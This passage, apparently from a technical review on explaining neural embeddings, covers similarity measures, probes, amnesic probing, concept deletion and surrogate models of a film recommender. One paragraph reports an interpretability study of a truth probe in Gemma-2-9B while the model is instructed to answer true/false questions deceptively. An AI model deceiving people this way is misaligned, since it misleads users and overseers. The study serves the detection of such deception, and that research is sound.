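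CKA and Bures similarity also depend on the units of the features. Suppose the readable features are exact copies of all three dimensions, but each is rescaled to a variance of 1. A regression on them recovers the embedding perfectly. Their CKA with the embedding is 100/(√3 × √6650), or 0.71, and their Bures similarity is 0.87, both lower than for the surrogate that has $z_1$ alone. Switching elevation from kilometres to metres would multiply its variance by a million and could change the CKA of a whole table of features. So anyone who wants to know how much of an embedding a set of readable features can explain should run a regression first.

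### What CKA averages over

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA and CCA can also be interpreted in terms of decoding. Suppose we assign a random target value to every input and train the best linear decoder to predict these values from each of the two spaces. Averaging the agreement between the two decoders' outputs over all random targets, and normalising it, gives CKA if training penalises large weights and CCA if it penalises large outputs.

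The penalty on weights explains why small dimensions have little effect on CKA. The standard deviation of $z_3$ is a quarter of that of $z_1$, so a decoder needs weights four times as large to get the same output from $z_3$. A decoder with penalized weights therefore mostly uses $z_1$.

Random targets are also unlike the tasks people care about. Harvey and colleagues describe a worst-case score as well, based on the single target on which the decoders agree least. The surrogate that has only $z_1$ has a normalised average of 0.98 but a worst-case score of 0, because no decoder can get $z_3$ from it. An auditor worried about one sensitive feature would care more about the worst-case score.

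### Random data with high scores

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether a high score guarantees that two sets of vectors hold the same information. They used electrode recordings from five earlier experiments on monkeys. In two, the monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. In the other three, they reached in one of eight directions, looked at objects from eight categories, and looked at textures and noise, respectively.

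For each experiment, the researchers filled a table of the same shape as the recordings with random numbers. An optimiser then adjusted the numbers to make the table more similar to the recordings, until the similarity score was near 1. During the optimisation, they trained decoders to predict a task variable from the table, such as whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion.

In one of the dot experiments, the scores for CKA and unregularised linear regression came near 1, but the decoders never did as well on the synthetic data as on the recordings. Ridge regression with cross-validation had the same problem at some penalty strengths. In other cases, the decoders did better on the synthetic data than on the recordings. The researchers suspected the optimiser had removed noise, but dropping the recordings' smallest components didn't reproduce the effect.

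They also looked for the score that marks a good match, meaning the score at which decoding accuracy had covered 90% of the distance from chance to its level on the recordings. In the other dot experiment, this threshold ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. For angular Procrustes, it was just above 0.5 in one dot experiment and above 0.8 in the other. A paper that calls a similarity of 0.8 high therefore needs to show what score marks a good match for its measure and data.

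To find out why, Cloos and colleagues tracked how well the synthetic data captured each principal component. The optimiser learned the largest component first under every measure. It picked up smaller ones much earlier when it was maximising angular Procrustes than when it was maximising CKA. They then replaced one component $k$ of a dataset with noise of the same variance and derived how much each score should drop. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of component $i$,

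$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{NBS} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

The measured scores matched these formulas on all five datasets. In the invented embedding, replacing $z_3$ with noise would lower CKA to 0.996 and Bures similarity to 0.95, but the angular Procrustes score would drop to 0.80 because arccosine is very steep near 1.

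This experiment is adversarial, since real models aren't random numbers tuned to get a high score. It shows that a high score can occur despite missing information, but not how often this happens with trained models. The paper acknowledges that the thresholds may also partly reflect the order in which this optimiser learned things. A simple remedy is to report R² separately for each principal component. For the surrogate that has only $z_1$, the values would be 1, 0 and 0, showing exactly which components are missing.

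### Equal scores and unequal networks

Cloos and colleagues also optimised pairs of scores together and found, on one dataset, that a high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA but not the reverse. Harvey and colleagues then proved more generally that if two suitably normalised spaces are close in Procrustes distance, their linear decoders agree closely on average. Spaces whose decoders agree closely on average can still be far apart in Procrustes distance when the differences between them are spread over many dimensions.

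Later work has shown that networks with nearly equal scores can differ internally. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and pushed the hidden units of some of them to specialise in particular digits. The specialised networks had almost the same CKA (0.976 for both), RSA (0.961 against 0.958) and Procrustes R² (0.941 against 0.950) as ordinary ones, but were less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28% against 32%). These scores ignore rotation, so they can't detect how information is divided among units. The paper concludes that its results limit the conclusions the scores can support, but don't invalidate the scores.

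A low score can be misleading too. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) changed a trained image classifier's weights in directions that barely affect its outputs, choosing steps that lowered its CKA with the original network. The weights changed by only 1.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1%. But the changed network ended up with a lower CKA with the original than an untrained network had, even for the best-matching pair of layers.

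For example, this could happen if the invented embedding gained a fourth dimension with a variance of 1,000 that the downstream model ignores. CKA with the old embedding would fall to about 0.08, although the old dimensions and the downstream outputs would not change. The paper doesn't establish that its classifier changed in this way.

Yamins and Nayebi argue in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) that the choice of measure matters little for networks that solve hard tasks without spare capacity. They prove that if two such networks match linearly at two successive layers, their individual units must also match, apart from scaling. The theorem requires every unit to have a nonlinear effect that the task uses. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks left fewer directions in which the weights could change freely, which fits the theory. But even their smallest network on the hardest task had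 many such directions, so trained networks may have a lot of spare capacity. The theorem also applies only to two networks that solve the same task, so it doesn't cover a surrogate built from rainfall and elevation.

### Alignment and readability

Two embeddings can have a perfect alignment score even when no one can interpret either of them. CKA, Procrustes and RSA with ordinary distances all give 1 when one embedding is a rotated copy of the other, but rotation doesn't make an embedding any easier to interpret. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) also notes that such scores don't show which features two models share or whether people could interpret those features.

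The comparison uses sparse autoencoders to separate two kinds of match: whether the learned features can translate one model's vectors into the other's, and whether the same features are active in both models for the same input. Training for one didn't reliably produce the other. In a human test, participants saw images that strongly activate a feature in one model and had to choose the images for the matching feature in another. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for features with good alignment scores as for features with poor ones. This comparison is more specific than CKA, but people can match two sets of pictures without being able to say what they have in common.

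Alignment can also come from a small part of each embedding. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compared image models with language models by checking how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also neighbours of its caption. For most of the language models, the score stayed the same or rose slightly when only enough principal components were kept to explain 40% of the variance. In those cases, the other 60% added nothing to the score, but a complete explanation of the embeddings would still have to account for it.

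An explanation may have too many features to read, even when each one is readable. None of the formulas includes the number of features, so a surrogate with 2,000 features and a recovery of 0.95 scores higher than one with five features and a recovery of 0.80, although the second may be the better explanation. O'Neill and colleagues' autoencoder used 64 active features for each scientific abstract, so fully explaining one abstract's reconstruction would take 64 labels, many more than most readers could use. Plotting recovery against the number of features would show how much each extra feature adds to recovery.

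Better models don't necessarily have more readable features either. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six vision models and tested the features on 377 people. Participants saw images that strongly activate a feature, with heatmaps showing where the feature responds. Some then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image, and others described the feature in words.

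On the clicking test, where random guessing would score 50, a standard classifier trained on labelled images scored 86. Four newer general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although it had the lowest clicking score of the six models.

The researchers then correlated readability with other properties of the models. The table gives the correlations with the clicking score.

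| Property of the model | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy at outlining objects | −0.54 | 0.27 |
| Match with human judgements of fine visual similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | 0.42 |
| Match with human judgements of broad similarity (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| How concentrated the features' responses are within an image | 0.91 | 0.01 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and readability are largely independent. But with only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to reach the usual 5% threshold, so the study could easily miss a moderate relationship. Most of the correlations with accuracy are negative, and the one between accuracy at outlining objects and how well people's descriptions fit the features is −0.77 (p = 0.07). The data are therefore also compatible with more capable models being harder to read.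 They count against the idea that models automatically become more readable as they become more capable.

Models that agreed with people about broad categories, such as a buffalo being more like a spider than like grass, had more readable features, but agreement on fine visual detail made no clear difference. The finding about broad categories is tentative because a second dataset of such judgements gave a correlation of 0.71 that wasn't significant (p = 0.11). Readability is more strongly linked to concentrated responses. A simple explanation is that when a feature responds to one spot, people have something definite to point at and name.

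### What the scores are good for

Despite these limits, alignment scores let us compare embeddings that have different widths and no common axes. They need no labels and little computation. Comparing 35 models in pairs by regression takes 1,190 fits, one in each direction for each of 595 pairs, while RSA needs only one table of distances per model and one correlation per pair.

*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 vision models to test how well each score separates families, such as convolutional networks and transformers. It calculated separation as the average similarity within a family minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread. RSA got 3.95, Procrustes 3.03 and unrestricted linear regression 2.02. Regression probably separates families less well because its flexible fit can find a good match between almost any two large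 models. The test assumes that models from one family should resemble each other, which the paper admits is a human intuition. It also doesn't measure whether anyone can interpret the embeddings.

The scores are more useful for explanation when one of the two spaces is readable. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared speech models with the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which phoneticians have long used to chart vowels. They averaged each model's vectors for each vowel, measured the distances between vowels, and correlated these with distances on the chart. Across 15 languages, the median RSA was 0.90 for trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for standard unlearned sound measurements, and 0.50 for untrained networks. So the trained models arrange vowels much as phoneticians do. But averaging removes differences between speakers and words,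 so the result covers only a small part of what the embeddings hold.

RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations in that study almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Without the untrained networks and other controls, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. The choice of vowels affected the size of the differences more than the choice of measure did. In English, the gap between trained models and standard sound measurements was about 0.055, but two analysts who each picked five vowels at random would report gaps that differed by 0.146 on average. Khaous and Wisniewski recommend listing every category in a comparison because none of the summary statistics they tried could replace the full list.

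## What an embedding contains and what a downstream model uses

Probes, recovery and alignment scores describe what an embedding contains. People often go on to draw conclusions about a model that takes the embedding as input. Suppose a classifier tells wheat from maize using AlphaEarth embeddings, and a decoding probe predicts rainfall from the same embeddings with an R² of 0.83. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier relies on rainfall, but this requires three premises:

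1. Rainfall is recoverable from the embedding.
2. Recoverable information is represented, so the embedding encodes rainfall itself and not just something that goes with it.
3. Represented information is used, so the classifier's answers depend on it.

A held-out score is direct evidence that rainfall is recoverable, but only for places like those in the test.

A probe can recover information that an embedding does not represent, by relying on a correlated feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of a probe for part of speech that detects how common a word is. Similarly, a probe could predict American rainfall fairly well from an embedding that stored only elevation and plant cover, but it would probably predict too much rain for an irrigated field in a desert.

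An embedding may contain information that a downstream model doesn't use. Belinkov notes that early work with probes largely assumed that represented information was used. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give a parallel from human vision. Grootswagers and colleagues found in 2018 that an object's category can be decoded from many parts of the visual system, but that only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

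### A classifier that depends on 5% of the variance

In the invented embedding with variances 80, 15 and 5, suppose the downstream model outputs "yes" when $z_3$ is positive and "no" otherwise, and that $z_3$ is positive half the time. A surrogate that reproduces $z_1$ and $z_2$ exactly and sets $z_3$ to its mean of zero has a recovery of 0.95, but the model then outputs "no" for every input, which matches its original output only half the time. Another surrogate that reproduces $z_3$ and sets the other two dimensions to zero has a recovery of 0.05, yet the model's outputs never change.

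Recovering part of $z_3$ helps less than one might expect. If the surrogate's version of $z_3$ has a correlation of $r$ with the real one, and both follow a normal distribution, their signs agree with probability

$$1 - \frac{\arccos r}{\pi}.$$

A surrogate that has $z_1$, $z_2$ and half of the variance of $z_3$ reaches a recovery of 0.975, but the classifier gives its original answer only 75% of the time. Matching 95% of the original answers requires a recovery of about 0.999. For this classifier, surrogates go from useless to good as recovery rises from 0.95 to 1.

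Most downstream models are less extreme. One might compute a score $w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + w_3z_3$. Because the dimensions are uncorrelated, dimension $j$ contributes $w_j^2v_j$ to the variance of the score, where $v_j$ is the variance of $z_j$. With weights of 1, 1 and 4, the contributions are 80, 15 and 80, so $z_3$ matters as much as $z_1$. Recovery depends only on the variances, not on the weights.

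The variances are also partly arbitrary. Multiplying $z_3$ by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves every score unchanged but raises the share of $z_3$ in the embedding's variance from 5% to 84%. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed how much the hidden layer of a linear network with one hidden layer can change without affecting the outputs. The hidden layer can stretch and rotate the information the task needs, and can add irrelevant information as long as the output weights cancel it. In one example, they arranged the hidden vectors of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs.

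They also proved that the freedom mostly disappears if the network has the smallest possible weights. The hidden vectors are then fixed except for rotations and reflections, and the similarities between them reflect the task. Robustness to random changes in the weights also limits the freedom, but robustness to noisy inputs does not. Since many training methods penalise large weights, the variance in a real embedding probably gives some information about what the network was trained to do. It gives much less information about a downstream model that someone else adds later.

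### Why an easy feature takes up more variance than a hard one

The same gap appeared in Lampinen and colleagues' small networks, although no one designed it. The networks computed an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether four inputs had an odd sum) equally well, but the easy feature explained about ten times as much of the variance in the last hidden layer. When the researchers plotted the first two principal components, the points formed two clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard feature was not visible.

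To check that the network used both features, Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between hidden vectors with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This reversed the network's answers about that feature, and only very large changes affected its answers about the other one. The hard feature needed a much smaller change, so its low share of the variance didn't mean it had a weak influence on the output.

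The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy feature first. Surprisingly, the variance due to that feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was improving on the hard one.

The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that aren't equivalent. A simpler example of a hard feature is one that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is on. One network might have hidden units for "X or Y" and "X and Y", and subtract the second from the first. A different network might have units for "X only" and "Y only", and add them.

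| X | Y | X or Y | X and Y | X only | Y only | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "or/and" units don't show which input was on when only one was, and the "only" units have the same values whether both inputs were on or both were off. So neither pair can be calculated from the other, even though both networks give the same answers.

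This also lowers the hard feature's score. If the four rows are equally common, an encoding probe that uses the answer to predict either pair of units gets an R² of one third. The units only compute the answer, but two thirds of their variance reflects the intermediate steps. For a unit that copies a single input, a probe that uses that input gets an R² of 1.

Both causes matter in Lampinen and colleagues' networks. When they trained on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature came out slightly ahead. That analysis requires already knowing which inputs the hard feature depends on, which researchers usually don't know for a real embedding.

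Nor can they correct for the bias with a general rule, because its direction varies. In some image networks, the object's colour was the easiest feature to learn and also explained the most variance. In ResNets, a type of network with shortcuts between layers, colour was still the easiest to learn, but shape explained more variance. (When the images contained several objects and the networks also had to compare them, this reversal went away.)

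### Using information that a probe can't read

A feature can also affect a model's output even when no simple probe can recover it. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it.

Suppose two people want a third to add their numbers, 12 and 30, without seeing them. Each adds a secret random number, 45 and 88 respectively, and keeps only the last two digits, which gives 57 and 18. The third person adds these to get 75. The secret numbers sum to 133, and subtracting the last two digits of that sum from 75 gives 42, the correct total. Fully homomorphic encryption extends this to any calculation. Every intermediate result looks like noise to anyone without the key, but the final output still depends on the hidden numbers in an orderly way.

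Trained networks are unlikely to work like homomorphic encryption, which is too slow for many practical purposes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the extra computation such schemes require may be part of the reason networks tend to use simpler formats. But milder cases are realistic, such as a feature that only a nonlinear probe can extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore separates three questions about a feature: whether the information is present, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a decoder has to be.

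### Features that the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode features that can't help with their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To test tense, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was then the same in every pair, so it couldn't help a network trained on these pairs choose the right answer.

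They trained four kinds of sentence encoder on this restricted data and on an equally large random sample of the full data. Then they trained a probe to predict tense from each encoder's sentence embeddings. For one encoder, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after restricted training and 82.9% after training on the random sample, compared with 50% for guessing. They repeated the test with sentences whose subjects were all singular, and again with sentences whose objects were all singular. Across all encoders and features, restricted training lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points, and sometimes raised it slightly.

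The automatic method for labelling tense agreed with the probe's labels only about 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences must have remained despite the restriction. But if the encoders kept tense mainly because it was useful, removing most of its variation should have made a clearer difference.

Much of the information came from the encoders' initial word embeddings, which already distinguish "walks" from "walked". With random initial word embeddings, the same encoder's tense score fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which was still above chance, and restricted training still made little difference. A network that must retain which words a sentence contains will probably retain some information about tense as a side effect.

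In an artificial version of the task, the sentences were strings of letters, and the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings, which had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" from the embedding with accuracy well above chance. When they made the embedding smaller, the probe's accuracy fell, while accuracy on the task stayed about the same. Large embeddings may therefore contain more irrelevant features because they have room for them.

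### Deleting a property and watching the output

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a given property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Amnesic Probing* that if BERT relies on part of speech to predict words, deleting part-of-speech information from its vectors should make its predictions worse.

To delete a property, they trained a linear probe for it and removed the directions that the probe relied on. For a direction $u$ of length one, this changes a vector $h$ to

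$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u.$$

They then trained a new probe on the altered vectors and repeated the process until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they fed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

The table gives the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. With nothing deleted, it predicted the word correctly about 94% of the time.

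| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
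| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but not used. A probe found them easily, and deleting them did no harm. This result applies only to the model's last step, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Deleting them did have a small effect when the researchers hid the word from BERT, as in its original training. Deleting phrase starts then lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and deleting phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for deleting random directions.

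Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between the probe's accuracy on a property and the effect of deleting that property (0.085, p = 0.87). The comparison covers only six properties, so it is weak evidence about probes in general, and the individual cases are more convincing.

The large drops are harder to interpret because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors leaves only 30, and deleting random directions was nearly as harmful. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For grammatical relation and detailed part of speech, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the property, so the original method gave no evidence that BERT used either property.

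They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, based on the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for the rest. LEACE is guaranteed to remove all linear information about the property. For grammatical relation, both delete 41 directions instead of more than 700. Word accuracy fell from 94% to 79% with mean projection and 87% with LEACE, while deleting 41 random directions lowered it by less than half a percentage point. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical relations here, but far less than the original drop to 7% suggested.

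Precise deletion is difficult even in principle. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can give weight to unrelated features even when the target feature alone would allow perfect accuracy. This happens if the unrelated feature also separates the hardest cases, because using both puts more distance between the classes.

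For example, suppose an embedding has gender on its first dimension and profession on its second, and a classifier uses only the sign of the second. A probe for gender might find the direction (0.8, 0.6), which mixes gender with profession. Removing that direction from the vector (2, 0.5) gives (0.48, −0.64), which flips the classifier's output. Someone would wrongly conclude from this that the classifier used gender.

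*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) used separate probes to measure such problems. It tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". A good intervention on the subject's grammatical number should change everything the embedding encodes about that number and nothing about the number of "keys". Every method tested showed a tradeoff between these two goals. Replacing a property's value, such as changing singular to plural, was much more reliable than deleting the property. The more reliable interventions also had larger effects on BERT's answers, so a weak effect may only mean that the intervention was unreliable.

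Researchers have since applied similar tests to learned features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 language model, while the model followed instructions to answer true/false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal vectors into features, then ranked the features by how well they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give less than one.

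Deleting 16 features that were in both top lists changed the answer for 13% of statements. Deleting 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. When features were ranked on one half of the data and tested on the other, the figures for slightly larger sets were 12%, 8.5% and 1%. So the features the probe relied on were a poor guide to what drove the answers, but much better than features picked at random.

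Lampinen and colleagues point out that in all these tests, researchers can intervene only on features they have already found, usually with probes, regression or principal components. If those methods miss a feature with little variance, nobody will test whether the model uses it.

### Recoverable and informative sounds

Nolasco, Cauzinille and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond task performance*, compared what animal-sound embeddings contain with what the tasks require. They used six audio models and about 34,000 recordings of dogs, bats, birds, marine mammals, mosquitoes and human speech. They calculated 88 acoustic features for each recording and trained probes to predict these features from the embeddings. Loudness features were the easiest to recover, with an R² of 0.76, and pitch features were the hardest, with an R² of 0.33.

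They then measured how informative each feature is about the labels, such as the species of bird or which dog is barking. The measure is

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $I(X;Y)$ is how much of it disappears once the feature's value is known. A score of 0 means that the feature reveals nothing about the label, and 1 means that it determines the label.

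Pitch features were among the most informative for birds and dogs, even though they were the hardest to recover. For mosquitoes and bats, loudness was both informative and easy to recover. For spoken words, no model reliably encoded more than about half of the ten most informative features. An embedding can therefore have high average recoverability but still lack some of the features that matter most for a task.

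The comparison still doesn't show what a classifier uses, as Nolasco and colleagues acknowledge. An embedding can contain a feature that is informative about the label while the classifier relies on another, equally informative one. Loudness might identify individual bats because some of them were closer to the microphone, but a classifier might not use it. To find out, someone would have to train the classifiers and intervene on the features, or replace the embeddings with surrogates.

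The low scores for pitch are also uncertain. The software that measured pitch was designed for human speech and may make many errors on animal sounds. If it does, even a perfect embedding would score low. And the researchers averaged each embedding over the whole recording, which can blur features that change over time.

### When the contents are what matters

Content explanations can still be useful. Ravichander and colleagues criticize only the use of probes to find out how a model does its own task. They note that when people reuse the embeddings for other purposes, a probe can reveal what information the embeddings contain, however it got there.

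Privacy audits, for example, need to test what embeddings contain, because anyone who holds the embeddings can train a new model on them. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier findings that text models encode attributes such as gender and race. If $z_3$ revealed someone's ethnicity, the auditor would need a decoding probe to find it, because ethnicity would score only 0.05 on recovery.

A positive result from the audit is more convincing than a negative one. If information is absent from an embedding, a downstream model with no other input can't use it. But neither a failed probe nor a successful deletion proves that the information is absent. When Elazar and colleagues deleted broad part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers came within about 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. An organisation that deletes a sensitive attribute with a linear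 method should therefore test the result with nonlinear probes before releasing the embeddings.

Content explanations also suit embeddings whose future uses are unknown. Google can't examine every model people will build on AlphaEarth, but it can publish a description of what the embeddings contain. Here even a feature's share of the variance is useful, since it affects how easily a new model can learn to use the feature.

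Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, shows why. If a quantity depends on several uncorrelated dimensions, the regression shrinks the weight on dimension $j$ to a fraction

$$\frac{n v_j}{n v_j + \alpha}$$

of its correct value on average, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. With 100 examples and a penalty of 500, the weight on $z_1$ keeps 94% of its correct value and the weight on $z_3$ only 50%. With 10,000 examples and the same penalty, the weight on $z_3$ keeps 99%. An explanation that covers only the high-variance features is therefore a better guide to what people will build with a few hundred labels than to what they will build with many thousands.

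## Partial explanations and the test of replacing the embedding

Probes and deletion experiments give only indirect evidence of what a downstream model needs. A more direct test is to replace the embedding with a surrogate and check whether the model's outputs change. If they change a lot, the surrogate is a partial explanation: it may describe part of the embedding correctly, but it leaves out something the model needs.

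### How the test works

The test has four steps:

1. Fit a surrogate on some of the inputs, for instance a regression that predicts each dimension of the embedding from readable features.
2. Compute the surrogate for held-out inputs and feed it to the downstream model, without retraining that model.
3. Compare the outputs with those for the original embeddings. How closely they match is the downstream agreement.
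4. Add the remainder to the average embedding, feed that to the model as well, and compare again.

The right measure of agreement depends on the output. It could be the average difference in stars for a predicted rating, the share of inputs that get the same label for a classifier, or the correlation between the two rankings for a search engine. Each measure needs a null baseline. For example, a classifier that answers "no" to 95% of inputs would probably give its original answer 95% of the time even if it received the average embedding for every input.

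One way to build the baseline into the score is

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{surrogate}} - m_{\text{average}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{average}}},$$

where $m$ measures how well the downstream model does its task with each kind of input. $F$ is 0 if the surrogate is no better than the average embedding and 1 if it is as good as the original.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study of the language model Gemma-2 2B, used a score of this form. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers kept about 1,000 of the model's internal components, replaced the rest with their averages, and got a mean score of 0.83. But the score's denominator is close to zero when the original model is unsure, which produces extreme scores. On the 16,433 sentences (out of 50,538) where the model was confident, the mean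 was only 0.53. The components worked well for about half of these sentences and failed almost completely for the rest, so few sentences scored near the mean.

The test's result also depends on which outputs it covers. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two principal components of a small network's hidden vectors, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its answers about the hard feature were at chance until the researchers kept at least four components. Someone who tested only the easy output would have judged two components to be enough.

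### What the remainder adds to the test

For a linear downstream model, feeding in the remainder adds little information. In the earlier example of the score $z_1 + z_2 + 4z_3$, the three dimensions contribute 80, 15 and 80 to the score's variance. A surrogate with $z_1$ and $z_2$ reproduces 95/175, or 54%, of that variance, and the remainder reproduces the other 46%.

With a nonlinear model, the two results need not add up to 100%. For example, a heavily penalised regression might return exactly half of every embedding, leaving the other half as the remainder. A classifier that only checks whether $z_3$ is positive would then give its original answers on both the surrogate and the remainder, so its success on the remainder wouldn't mean that the surrogate lacks anything.

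The opposite can happen with a classifier that answers "yes" when $z_1$ and $z_3$ have the same sign. If the surrogate keeps only $z_1$ and the remainder keeps only $z_3$, with the missing dimension set to zero in each, the classifier always answers "no". Neither part is useful alone, then, even though together they determine every answer.

A change in output also doesn't always mean that information is missing, because a network may perform badly on vectors unlike those it normally receives. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which putting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction into a language model hurt its predictions more than random changes of the same size did. In follow-up work, this gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real vectors. A fair control for the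 replacement test would therefore move each embedding as far as the replacement does, but towards another input's embedding.

Retraining the downstream model on the surrogate would not show whether the original model can use it. A rotated copy of an embedding contains the same information, so a newly trained linear model would do just as well on it, but the original model would probably fail. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity but preserve different linear readouts.

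Deshpande then trained autoencoders on the inner vectors of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with an extra penalty for changing what newly fitted linear models would predict. This reduced such changes by about 11% with almost no effect on the reconstruction error. When the reconstructions were fed into the unchanged network, it predicted ordinary text about as well as with standard autoencoders, but did worse at choosing which of two names completes a sentence. Preserving information for new models therefore doesn't guarantee that the existing model will give the same outputs.

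### Replacing the films in a recommender

Datta and colleagues applied the replacement step to a film recommender, using MovieLens 20M, which has about 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users. They took the readable features from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB) and from DBTropes, a machine-readable copy of a wiki about storytelling conventions. They gave each genre, director or similar attribute its own column. They dropped columns that varied too little between films, and also dropped films that had hardly any of this information.

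For each dimension $j$ of the film vectors, Datta and colleagues trained a model $f_j$ to predict film $i$'s value $q_{ij}$ from its readable features $a_i$. They then put the predictions into the recommender's dot product with user $u$'s vector $p_u$:

$$\hat r_{ui} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_{uj}\,q_{ij} \approx \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_{uj}\,f_j(a_i).$$

The result is called a shadow model. It keeps the original users' vectors and multiply-and-add step, so a given change in a film's vector has the same effect on the rating in both models.

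They scored each shadow model on its average error in predicting the film dimensions and on the average difference between its ratings and the recommender's. The paper doesn't mention setting films aside for scoring, so the errors could be larger for new films. Decision trees beat linear regressions on both scores, but by much more on the ratings. As the number of dimensions grew, the linear models predicted the film vectors more accurately, but their ratings moved further from the recommender's.

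Datta and colleagues suspect that the linear models' errors had a consistent bias, which accumulates when the products are summed. For example, suppose a recommender has 50 dimensions, a user's weights are all 1, and the linear models are off by 0.02 on every dimension. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the rating is typically off by 0.02 × √50, or about 0.14 stars. If they all have the same sign, the rating is off by a full star, though the error on each dimension is no larger.

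A decision-tree surrogate for a 50-dimensional recommender scored best on both film vectors and ratings. The runner-up on film vectors was a tree for a 20-dimensional recommender, and the runner-up on ratings was a deeper tree for a 12-dimensional one. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, since the two runners-up had fairly similar errors and approximated different recommenders. The arithmetic is more convincing because it shows that the surrogate closest to the vectors need not be closest on the ratings.

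### Explaining the shadow model

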